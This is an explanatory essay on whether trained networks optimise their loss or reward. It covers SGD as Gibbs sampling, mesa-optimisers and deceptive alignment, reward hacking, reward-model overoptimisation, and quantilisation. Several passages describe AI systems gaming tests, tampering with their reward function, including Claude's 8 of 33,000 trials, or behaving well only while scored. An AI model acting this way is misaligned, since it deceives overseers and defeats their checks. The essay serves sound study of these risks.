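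Suppose a single weight w has a loss of w²/2, whose slope is w, and random batches of b examples add Gaussian noise with variance 1/b to that slope. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and batches of 10, the weight keeps moving around zero with a variance of about 0.005. A Boltzmann distribution for this loss has a variance of 1/β, so the weight behaves as if it had a temperature of about 0.005. In general, the temperature is close to η/(2b), so doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the temperature, and doubling the batch size roughly halves it.

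*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) used this behaviour, choosing the learning rate so that SGD would approximate a Bayesian posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls SGD "formally a Gibbs sampler", assuming that the noise has the same size in every direction and changes slowly as the weights change.

The equal-noise assumption fails badly in real networks. If the example has a second weight, so that the loss is (w₁² + w₂²)/2, and the noise for w₁ has four times the variance of the noise for w₂, then the temperatures are about 0.02 for w₁ and 0.005 for w₂. The joint distribution that SGD samples from is still an exponential, but at a temperature of 0.005 it is the Boltzmann distribution for w₁²/8 + w₂²/2, not for the training loss.

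Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, prove under some assumptions that SGD minimises the average of an implicit loss, minus a temperature times entropy, and that this implicit loss equals the specified training loss only if the noise is the same in every direction. In the image classifiers they measured, the rank of the noise was about 1 per cent of the number of weights, so there was almost no noise in most directions. They also found slow periodic movements in the weights of a small network trained for 100,000 passes through its data. Weights that circulate like this are not at thermal equilibrium, where every movement is as frequent as its reverse.

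For one solvable case, *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives a distribution for SGD that lies entirely on a line in a high-dimensional space. The Bayesian posterior spreads over the whole space, so the KL divergence between the two is infinite in both directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that only multiply matrices. It finds that if the training labels contain random errors, each learned feature ends with an approximately Boltzmann distribution. Without such errors, the batch noise dies away as the network fits the data, and the distribution collapses to a single point.

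A similar collapse appears in ordinary networks. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, trained image classifiers for 1.6 million steps at various fixed learning rates. They measured the loss, estimated the entropy of the weights, and defined the temperature as the change in loss per unit of entropy. In a network too small to memorise its data, the temperature rose steadily with the learning rate. In a larger network, it fell towards zero at low learning rates. These results support a trade-off between loss and entropy, but they don't test the exponential formula, because they calculated the temperature from the same measurements it was meant to explain and compared only distributions produced by other learning rates.

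The best evidence that the Gibbs picture is roughly right comes from networks that weren't trained to equilibrium. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment on small yes-or-no classification problems. In most experiments, they stopped training each network as soon as it classified all its training examples correctly. They then counted how often the networks produced each pattern of labels on a test set and compared the counts with an estimate of the Bayesian posterior. The two correlated strongly, although the posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Changing the batch size or training algorithm made smaller differences.

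Networks stopped this early had no time to reach equilibrium. A more likely explanation is that far more weight settings produce some patterns of labels than others, so both random sampling and SGD usually find those patterns. The result is limited as evidence about preferences because two networks counted as the same if they agreed on the test set, even though they could behave differently in any other situation.

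### Distributions over networks and over outcomes

Even if training sampled perfectly from the Gibbs posterior, the result would be a distribution over networks. The exponential formula has now appeared with three kinds of option:

| | What the probabilities are about | Score in the exponent | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs posterior | Which network training produces | Minus the training loss | Prior over weights |
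| RLHF optimum | Which response one network gives | Reward | Original model |
| Softmax agent | Which action the agent takes | Utility | Default behaviour |

The β in the first row has no fixed relation to the β in the others. Suppose we train networks to predict a fair coin. Raising the Gibbs posterior's β concentrates probability on networks that give heads a probability of one half. This makes the choice of network more predictable, but tosses generated by such a network are still as random as the coin's. The low loss of these networks also doesn't mean that they rank heads, tails or anything else.

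### Learned objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish a system that someone has optimised from a system that itself optimises. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because the designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle and the cap itself does no searching. Most image classifiers are not optimisers by this definition either.

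If training produces a network that searches, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser and distinguish three objectives. The base objective is the loss or reward that training uses to select the network. The mesa-objective is the one the network uses in its own search. The behavioural objective is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the network's actions.

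"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that searches for routes to doors and an agent that searches for routes to red things both get full reward in every training maze. In a maze with a blue door and a red object elsewhere, the first agent gets 1, while the second plans just as competently but goes to the red object and gets 0.

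This example shows that the inference isn't logically valid, because the same reward is compatible with different objectives. It doesn't show how often training produces the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an illustration. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet many people decide not to have children. They say this analogy wouldn't survive intense scrutiny, and that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives.

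A network might also have its own objective and pursue the base objective only as a means to it, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Such a network could have a very low training loss, and would try to keep it low for a while, without valuing low loss for its own sake.

We can always assign a system a behavioural objective, but it may be trivial. A bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd planners could fit any behaviour. To claim that a network has a mesa-objective, we need evidence about its internal workings or its behaviour in new situations.

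### Reward as a force on the weights

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, made a more radical objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Hubinger and colleagues ask whether the learned objective matches the reward. Turner argues that a reward function generally shouldn't count as an objective in the first place, because all it does in training is change the network. His argument concerns policy-gradient algorithms that don't plan, such as PPO. The simplest of these, REINFORCE, lets the agent try an action and then applies

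new w = w + η × reward × (slope of the log probability of that action at w).

The reward sets the size of the step, but the formula does not give the network a representation of reward or an inclination to seek it.

In Turner's example, people press a button to reward a robot for putting trash away. To add numbers to the example, suppose the robot puts trash away with probability 0.5 (reward 1), does nothing with probability 0.499 (reward 0) and presses the button itself with probability 0.001 (reward 100). With a learning rate of 0.1 applied directly to the logits, putting trash away once raises the odds of doing so again rather than doing nothing by about 10 per cent. In 100 attempts at the starting probabilities, the robot has a 90 per cent chance of never pressing the button. It will usually learn to put trash away reliably without discovering the action with a hundred times the reward.

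The argument is vulnerable because, by the same calculation, the update from a single press would raise the robot's probability of pressing the button to more than 99.9 per cent. Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy assume that the agent tries everything often enough for such accidents to happen. Turner replies that no real system explores like that, since one that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do. He expects that a robot that cares about trash will then refuse to press it, because doing so would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons. This requires the robot to care about trash first and to be able to foresee how an update would change it.

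Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward in training. He is answering the common counter-argument that such selection must favor agents that want reward. If an agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. Turner also cites evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce animals that value genetic fitness above all.

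Potential shaping, as in the example of the commuter and the cafés, shows that a reward function can include terms that express no preference. It adds terms to the rewards without changing the ranking of policies, and an engineer might add them to speed up learning, without any preference about cafés. This also counts against treating rewards as utilities, but rewards that a designer works out from someone's utilities still express that person's preferences, whatever the trained agent ends up wanting.

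### Four usages of "loss"

In a related essay, Turner traces some of the confusion to the word "loss", which people use for four different things. We can illustrate each with the spam filter:

- The physical loss is the computation that ran on the programmer's machine and changed the weights.
- The mathematical loss is the formula, such as −log q(x), about which people prove theorems.
- A loss may also "represent" a goal, as when someone says that log loss is aligned with the goal of a clean mailbox.
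- An agent may "care about" loss, so that a low loss is part of what it wants.

Turner would keep the physical and mathematical usages and drop talk of a loss that represents a goal, because he finds it unclear what such a claim predicts. It could mean that only a clean mailbox gives a low loss, or that training with this loss will produce a filter that keeps the mailbox clean, and either can be true without the other. Dropping such talk seems too strict. It is useful to know whether a loss gives bad behaviour a high score, since training can correct only mistakes that raise the loss. Log loss did not give bad behaviour a high score for settings C and D when the mail program deleted everything above 50 per cent.

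The last usage matters most here, because "it wants low L" could describe several different agents. Leo Gao, a researcher whom Turner quotes, points out that for an agent that is part of the physical world, any preference about reward is a preference about some fact in that world. An agent might want a certain computer register to hold a high number, or want training to keep its current policy. The table applies this to a filter that can also act.

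| What the filter wants | What it might do about a message that is hard to classify |
|---|---|
| Accurate predictions about the owner's mail | Study the sender's earlier messages |
| A low number in the register that stores the loss | Overwrite the register |
| Mail that is easy to predict | Block unusual senders |
| To be the version that the programmer keeps | Classify carefully, but only while someone is scoring it |

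All four filters could give the same answers on recorded mail. Someone who predicts that a system "wants low loss" has to say which filter it would act like.

### Systems that search and systems that repeat

Whether reward is a system's target may depend on how the system chooses. Beren Millidge, writing for the research company Conjecture in 2022, distinguished direct from amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser searches for an answer to each new situation. An amortised optimiser learns from many solved cases a function that maps a situation straight to an answer, which takes a lot of computation at first but little for each answer afterwards. A chess program that searches by exploring possible moves needs only the rules and enough computing power, whereas an amortised one has to train on millions of games.

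A direct optimiser built to search for high reward has reward as its target. Turner agrees that this is true of AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to plan for maximum reward. An amortised agent repeats and generalises the behaviour that led to reward in training. In a familiar chess position, the two can make the same move. If we changed the rules so that losing the queen won the game, the direct optimiser would start giving its queen away as soon as it had the new rules, but the amortised agent would keep protecting its queen until we retrained it.

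Many systems combine the two. Go programs such as AlphaGo guide their search with learned functions that suggest moves and judge positions. Millidge expected advanced AI to be a mainly amortised hybrid of this kind, though he was very uncertain.

Millidge also considered whether training an amortised system might create a direct optimiser inside it. A response to Millidge's essay, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, notes that a direct optimiser sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimiser. Millidge thought that powerful search would be hard to fit into a single pass through a network, because a pass has a fixed length and can't loop. But he allowed that search might develop across many passes, since a language model reads its own earlier words. This possibility matters more now that developers train models to write out long reasoning before they answer. Such a model can list several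 plans and compare them, but it compares them by a learned standard, which need not be the reward.

An early commenter on the essay objected more broadly that nearly any system, including a dangerous one, can be described as modelling a distribution. The term "amortised" describes how a network's designers trained it, but doesn't specify what the trained network does internally.

### When a system can model its own scoring

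Critics of Turner's essay think he underestimates capable systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, records that the writer gwern disagreed with him, saying that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

One argument for this view is based on the variety of training tasks. If an agent is trained to solve mazes, write sonnets and repair software, few of its tasks will strengthen a concern specific to mazes, but a habit of working out what earns reward helps with all of them. Turner himself raised this possibility in 2022, but answered that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

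That answer works only while doing the task as asked also earns the most reward. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 programming tasks have an error in their automatic tests. An agent that always writes what the user asked for passes 980, while an agent that writes whatever the tests will accept passes all 1,000. The 20 faulty tasks favour the agent that models its scorer, and this advantage can accumulate over thousands of updates. Still, that agent doesn't necessarily care about reward. It may have learned to look up the answers that the tests expect, which would also pass all 1,000.

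In 2022, Turner doubted that thoughts about reward would occur early enough in training for reward to strengthen them. He now points out that a language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so such thoughts can occur from the start. The model may also have learned from that text that clever AI systems seek reward, and may imitate them. Turner considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

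### Evidence from reward hacking

In the same reply, Turner argues that the term "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a system produces a high-scoring output in an unintended way, for example by writing the expected answers to the tests into a program. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. He regards nearly everything observed so far as specification gaming, which he says happens often in leading models. Many people instead take the fact that language models often exploit flaws in their scoring as proof that the models want reward.

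Different situations would separate the possible explanations for a model that passes its tests:

| Situation | Model that does the requested task | Model that has learned to copy expected answers | Model that pursues the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests match the request | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The tests contain an error | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The expected answers are hidden | Passes | Fails | Passes |
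| It can set its own score without doing the task | Does the task | Looks for answers to copy | Sets the score |

Reports of models that cheat on tests mostly concern the second row. They are evidence against the idea that the model always does what the user asked, but they don't distinguish between the last two columns.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, comes closer to the last row. As Turner describes it, the experimenters gradually nudged Claude towards modifying its own reward function, which was plainly broken. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02 per cent. A system that wanted reward above all and understood its opportunity would presumably have done so far more often, so the result is evidence against that description of Claude. But the rate could also be low because Claude rarely noticed the opportunity or had learned that tampering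 is forbidden. The result is also weak evidence about later models trained with more reinforcement learning.

A system could also optimise reward without tampering. It might complete every task honestly because that brings the most reward, and its behaviour would look the same as if it valued the tasks themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a July incident seemed mainly motivated by learning how their scorer worked. That interest could come from wanting a high score for its own sake or for some further purpose.

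A model's written reasoning isn't enough to establish whether it values reward for its own sake. Turner sees at least four possible explanations for a model writing that it should do something to get a higher reward. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from text about AI, treating reward as a means to another goal, or valuing reward for its own sake.

He therefore proposes a test in which the model faces a clear choice between leaving a task undone for more reward and completing it for no extra reward. To count as a reward optimiser, a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximise reward, would have to choose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and also try to influence the reward signal. Finding the same behaviour in a model that had never read about AI would help to identify the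 cause, because imitation of stories about AI couldn't explain it.

### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Researchers can ask a trained model which outcomes it prefers and fit a utility function to its answers, instead of starting from the loss. Mazeika and colleagues tried this in 2025, and critics have questioned how stable such preferences are.

If a Bradley-Terry model fit the system's choices well, that would be informative, because it can't fit most sets of choices well. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs, but the Bradley-Terry model has only 99 independent differences in utility to match them. It would probably fit badly if the system answered each question without regard to the others.

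The fit can hide instability, though. Suppose one model picks A over B 60 per cent of the time whichever option the question mentions first. Another picks A 90 per cent of the time when A comes first and 30 per cent when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, each model picks A 60 per cent of the time and has a fitted gap of 0.41 at β = 1. The first model weakly prefers A, but the second mostly picks whichever option comes first, and the gap doesn't predict its choices in either order. Reporting the two orders separately would reveal the difference, and similar checks could vary the wording, the language or the surrounding conversation.

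Even if a language model's answers are stable, their source is uncertain. A model that had only learned to predict what people write might reproduce the fairly consistent opinions in its training text. The fitted utilities would then describe its answers to survey questions accurately but might not predict what it does when it operates a computer. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the fit estimates a behavioural objective for one kind of behaviour, but it can't establish that the model searches for outcomes that score well on that objective.

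It would also be hard to test the original inference with such a survey. Researchers could add "your training loss falls" to the list of outcomes, but the phrase is as ambiguous as the four filters, and a model could rank it highly because of what it has read about AI. They would learn more by giving the model a real opportunity to lower its loss by doing worse on the task, and varying how much worse it would have to do.

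## What an agent's objective must specify besides a utility function

Developers have to choose an objective for a system, even though training may not give it the one they intended. For an ideal maximiser, a utility function and the probabilities of each action's results determine every choice except ties. The designer can train those probabilities separately from the utilities, as the clinic did with its X-rays. An agent that chooses by softmax or under a KL penalty also needs a value of β relative to the scale of the utilities, a reference distribution, and a list of what counts as a separate option.

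Suppose an assistant books travel for someone who values the train at 1 and the coach at 0. A utility maximiser always books the train. The table starts with a softmax agent and then changes one input at a time, keeping the utilities fixed.

| β | Reference distribution | Options | Chance of booking the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform | Train, coach | 73% |
| 5 | Uniform | Train, coach | 99% |
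| 1 | Past bookings, 90% by coach | Train, coach | 23% |
| 1 | Uniform | Train, ten coach departures | 21% |

### β when consequences compound

A low β usually only makes an agent less consistent, but in some problems it leaves the agent with no well-defined value to maximise. In an example from Pitis, a safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the weight of all later rewards, while a risky action gives a reward of −25 and doubles that weight, as some investments might. The best plan is to take the safe action every time, which has a total value of 20.

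If the agent takes the risky action a third of the time, the weight on the future stays constant on average. Every step therefore contributes the same expected amount, a reward of −1.67 plus an entropy bonus of 0.64/β. If β is below about 0.38, the bonus is larger than the loss and the total grows without limit. The soft Bellman equation then has no finite solution, although maximising the same rewards without the bonus would give a finite value. Pitis rules out such cases by assuming that the far future eventually stops mattering under every policy.

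### The reference distribution and the cost of a route

*A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose objective penalizes each move through a grid and the information they process when deciding where to go. These agents can prefer a longer route if it is simpler to follow. Which route is simpler depends on the reference distribution.

Suppose a robot can go straight on, left or right at each step, each move adds 1 to its loss, and the KL coefficient is 1. A short route takes 8 moves, four of them turns, and a long route takes 10 moves, one of them a turn. With a uniform reference policy, the KL penalty adds log 3 per move, so the short route has the lower total loss, at 16.8 against 21.0. If the reference policy goes straight on 90 per cent of the time and turns each way 5 per cent of the time, the KL penalty is 3.0 for a turn and only 0.1 for a straight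 move. The long route then has the lower total loss, at 13.9 against 20.4.

Archer and colleagues point out that, under a uniform reference, ruling out south and west counts as effort even if the agent's goal always lies to the north or east. They prefer a reference that reflects the agent's own behaviour. This is sensible for measuring effort, but it would be a poor way to keep an agent close to a safe default, because the reference changes with the agent's behaviour.

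### Options that form a continuum

With trains and coaches, a designer can at least count the options. Suppose instead that a van can cover 60 kilometres at any speed from 20 to 60 kilometres per hour, and the customer doesn't mind how long it takes. If the designer treats all speeds as equally likely by default, the trip takes more than two hours 25 per cent of the time. If the designer treats all travel times from one to three hours as equally likely, the figure is 50 per cent.

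Pitis describes this choice of measure as an additional modelling input. Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions, uses ordinary length or volume as its measure, in whatever coordinates describe the actions. An engineer who switches from describing actions by speed to describing them by travel time may therefore change the agent's behaviour without meaning to.

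### Over-optimising a learned reward

A designer who suspects that the utility function is wrong might hope that a low β or a strong KL penalty will limit the damage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as optimisation continues. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

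The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score was much higher by then. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The experiments used two methods of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 nats for 10 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores closely followed these formulas:

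best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The values of a and b depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. The score returns to its starting level at 4 times the divergence where it peaked under the first formula, and at 7.4 times under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a fit to data they already had.

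Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty raised the proxy score at any given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect was like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent normal noise of the same variance, the true score keeps rising, half as fast as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues suspect that the proxy fails on responses unlike those it was trained on. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

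These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small by current standards. The gold model was also a neural network of the same kind as the proxies, and may have shared errors with them that people would not make. The setup also could not measure the gap between what annotators choose and what they want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in DPO and related methods. Instead of a gold score, it used the rate at which GPT-4 judged the model's answers better than human-written ones. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the objective for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

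The same study found that models relied more on simple features such as length when their capacity was limited, either by their size or by a small KL budget. A small KL budget may therefore push a model towards the crudest ways of raising its score, since these require the least change.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

In these experiments the reward's error grew gradually. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty may give no protection when the reward is extremely wrong on a few rare responses.

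Suppose the original model gives a certain nonsense response with probability one in a million, and the reward function wrongly assigns it 10,000. All other responses have rewards near zero. A new policy gives the nonsense 1 per cent of the time and otherwise copies the original model. Its KL divergence is

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.082 nats,

and its average reward is about 100 higher. The divergence is tiny because the policy behaves almost exactly as before 99 per cent of the time.

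The optimum of the KL-regularised objective can be much worse than this policy. With a KL coefficient of 724, the optimal policy gives the nonsense about half the time. Raising the coefficient to 1,000 reduces this to 2.2 per cent, but a correct reward gap of 1 between two other responses then changes their odds by only 0.1 per cent. A coefficient large enough to suppress the error would also prevent the model from learning almost anything from the correct rewards.

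The theorem concerns heavy-tailed reward distributions, which have many such responses: the chance of a reward exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. The table compares a heavy tail, where this chance is t^(−1.5), with a lighter one, where it is exp(−t). In each row, a policy raises the probability of rewards above t to 100/t, which adds at least 100 to the average reward.

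| t | Probability of rewards above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 99.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.0011 | 100 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.000013 | 100 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence approaches zero while the gain in reward remains. The same holds for any number larger than 100, so some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no divergence. If the true utility has a light tail, a divergence near zero also means that average true utility barely changes, however much the average reward rises.

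A light tail prevents this. By the variational principle, for any positive τ, the average reward of any policy is at most

τ × KL divergence + τ × log(average of exp(reward/τ) under the original model).

For the light tail in the table and τ = 2, the last average is 2. A policy with a divergence of 0.082 therefore has an average reward below 1.6, compared with 1 for the original model. For a heavy tail, the last average is infinite at every τ, so the formula gives no upper limit on the average reward.

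Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true utility are independent and light-tailed, and the true utility has no upper limit, then lowering the KL coefficient towards zero raises average true utility without limit. For example, if both are normal with variance 1, the optimal model at a coefficient of 0.5 has an average reward 4 higher than the original model's, and 2 of that gain is true utility while the rest is error.

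### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 responses written by the chat model Llama 7B. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that one model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these 1 per cent of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a developer could choose the best of about 1.7 million ordinary responses.

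This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. A network with a limited input length also has a maximum reward, so its tail can't be infinitely heavy, but a tail that is heavy over a wide enough range still causes the problem.

Light tails also don't help much if the size of the error depends on quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the quality of responses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward equals quality, except that responses within one standard deviation of the average also get random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Among responses with rewards above 6, those with noise outnumber those whose quality is actually above 6 by more than a million to one. The average quality of the selected responses therefore stays at no more than about 1, however strictly a developer selects for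 reward.

Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall even though reward models seem to have light tails. Another possible explanation is that the proxies in the earlier experiments had heavy-tailed errors.

A designer can remove the tail by limiting the reward to a fixed range, but this may introduce another error. Financial returns have heavy tails, so an agent that trades shares under such a reward would have no incentive to stop a loss already past the lower limit from becoming ruinous.

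### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed a different way of limiting an agent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of her work, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantiliser, which ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction of a reference distribution. The reference distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

A quantiliser that uses the top 1 per cent gives each action in that group 100 times its reference probability and every other action zero. An action that straddles the cut-off gets a smaller multiple. Because no action becomes more than 100 times as likely, expected harm is at most 100 times the reference's. In the earlier example, the quantiliser would produce the nonsense response at most once in 10,000 attempts, however large its false reward.

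The table compares this limit with limits on the KL divergence.

| Policy | KL divergence from the reference | Highest possible chance of the nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.0001% |
| Any policy with a KL limit of 0.082 | Up to 0.082 | 1% |
| Quantiliser, top 1% | 4.6 | 0.01% |
| Any policy with a KL limit of 4.6 | Up to 4.6 | 38% |

The quantiliser has a large KL divergence from the reference, yet it is much safer than some policies with a very small one. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which each response's probability changes, so making one rare response many times more likely can have little effect on it. Quantilisation limits how many times more likely any response can become.

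The softmax tilt has no such fixed cap. With a KL coefficient of 1,000, it makes the nonsense about 22,000 times as likely as before. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a coefficient of 0.22 keeps every increase below a factor of 100, but that limit depends on the range of the reward. The quantiliser uses only the order of the rewards, so exaggerating a reward that is already the highest changes nothing.

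### What the bound assumes

A limit of 100 times the reference's harm is useful only if that harm is small. An online essay, *when to use quantilization*, separates an action's true value into the reward the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. It assumes that the average hidden loss under the reference is at most a known number k, because a person who forgets to penalise some mistake probably doesn't make that mistake often. The average hidden loss for the top fraction q is then at most k/q.

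Suppose k is 0.01, and the average written reward is 0 for the reference, 0.5 for its top 10 per cent and 0.8 for its top 1 per cent. Subtracting the largest possible hidden loss leaves guaranteed values of −0.01, 0.4 and −0.2 respectively, so the designer should choose the top 10 per cent. Taylor proved that no other strategy earns more written reward under the same cap on how much any action's probability can rise. A strategy that exceeded the cap on some action could incur a larger hidden loss, because all the hidden harm might be in that action.

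This argument assumes that hidden effects can only be losses. According to the essay, if hidden losses can't exceed a known limit, maximising the written reward may be better. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as bad, only copying the reference has a guarantee. For example, two actions might be equally likely under the reference and have hidden values of plus and minus a million, which average to zero. A quantiliser could drop the good action and keep the bad one.

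The bound also depends on what the designer treats as one choice. Suppose a harmful plan requires three unusual actions in a row, each with a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, so the whole plan has a probability of 1 in a billion. An agent that quantilises over whole plans, using the top 1 per cent, follows this plan at most once in 10 million attempts. An agent that quantilises each action separately can make each one 100 times as likely, so it may follow the plan as often as once in 1,000 attempts. The designer must therefore specify whether the limit applies to single actions or whole plans. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

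*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilisation to agents whose reward signal is sometimes false. Suppose an agent observes a reward of at least 0.9 in each of 100 states, but the true reward in five of them is zero. A quantilising agent that picks one of the 100 at random and stays there gets an average true reward of at least 0.855. A maximiser goes to the state with the highest observed reward, which may well be one of the five. The guarantee is much weaker if the agent can't stay in one state and has to spend most of its time travelling between good ones.

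The fraction is hard to choose. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering it will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. It adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it modifies itself or builds another agent. MIRI is more hopeful about this second problem, because handing a decision to a maximiser may be so unusual under the reference distribution that the quantiliser rarely does it.

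Quantilisation can also be safe but useless. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward's error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the responses with the very highest rewards are no better on average than the original model's. A quantiliser that sampled only from a tiny top fraction of responses would then be no better and no worse on average than its reference.

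### Whether preferences are the right target

Limits on optimisation are meant to protect against a mismatch between the written reward and what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems shouldn't aim at people's preferences in the first place. They reject four assumptions that they find in much of the field:

- People's behaviour is well described as roughly maximising a utility function.
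- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build AI systems that do so.
- A system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- A system aligned with many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

One objection is to Completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options. Someone might be unable to rank a career in teaching against one in nursing. If they valued the two equally, slightly higher pay for teachers would make them prefer teaching, but many people would still be unable to rank the two. A utility function gives each career a single number, so it can't represent this attitude. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention ranges of utility as an alternative. If teaching is worth between 4 and 8 and nursing between 5 and 7, neither is better, and raising the whole range for teaching by 0.1 doesn't change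 that.

Another objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences vary with context and change over time. A system that tries to satisfy them has no fixed target. Expected-utility theory doesn't help here, because it doesn't restrict which preferences are acceptable. For example, someone who enjoys cruelty can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

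They propose instead to align each system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and to have everyone affected negotiate those standards. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan and hopes for praise. An annotator would choose the flattering answer if judging by what the user would like, but the honest one if judging by the standard of a good assistant.

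A defender of preference-based methods can reply that any trained system still needs some ranking. Both annotators mark one answer as chosen and the other as rejected, and a developer could train on either set of marks with the same loss function. The average loss also ranks every setting of the network's weights, whatever standard the annotators applied.

The reply is correct, but it supports a weaker position than the four assumptions. A ranking of answers by honesty doesn't have to match anyone's overall preferences or come from a utility function over everything that might happen in the world. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explicitly allow for tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally.

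Changing the target leaves the technical problems in place. If 60 per cent of annotators think a good assistant should answer bluntly and 40 per cent think it should answer gently, a Bradley-Terry fit pools their judgements just as it pools tastes. A reward model trained on judgements of honesty can also be wrong about rare answers, and a policy can exploit the error.

Role standards may also leave some pairs of answers unranked, but the system still has to give each answer a probability. For such a pair, the designer could have the system ask the user or keep the reference distribution's odds between the two answers. The role standard doesn't determine which, so the designer has to specify that as well.
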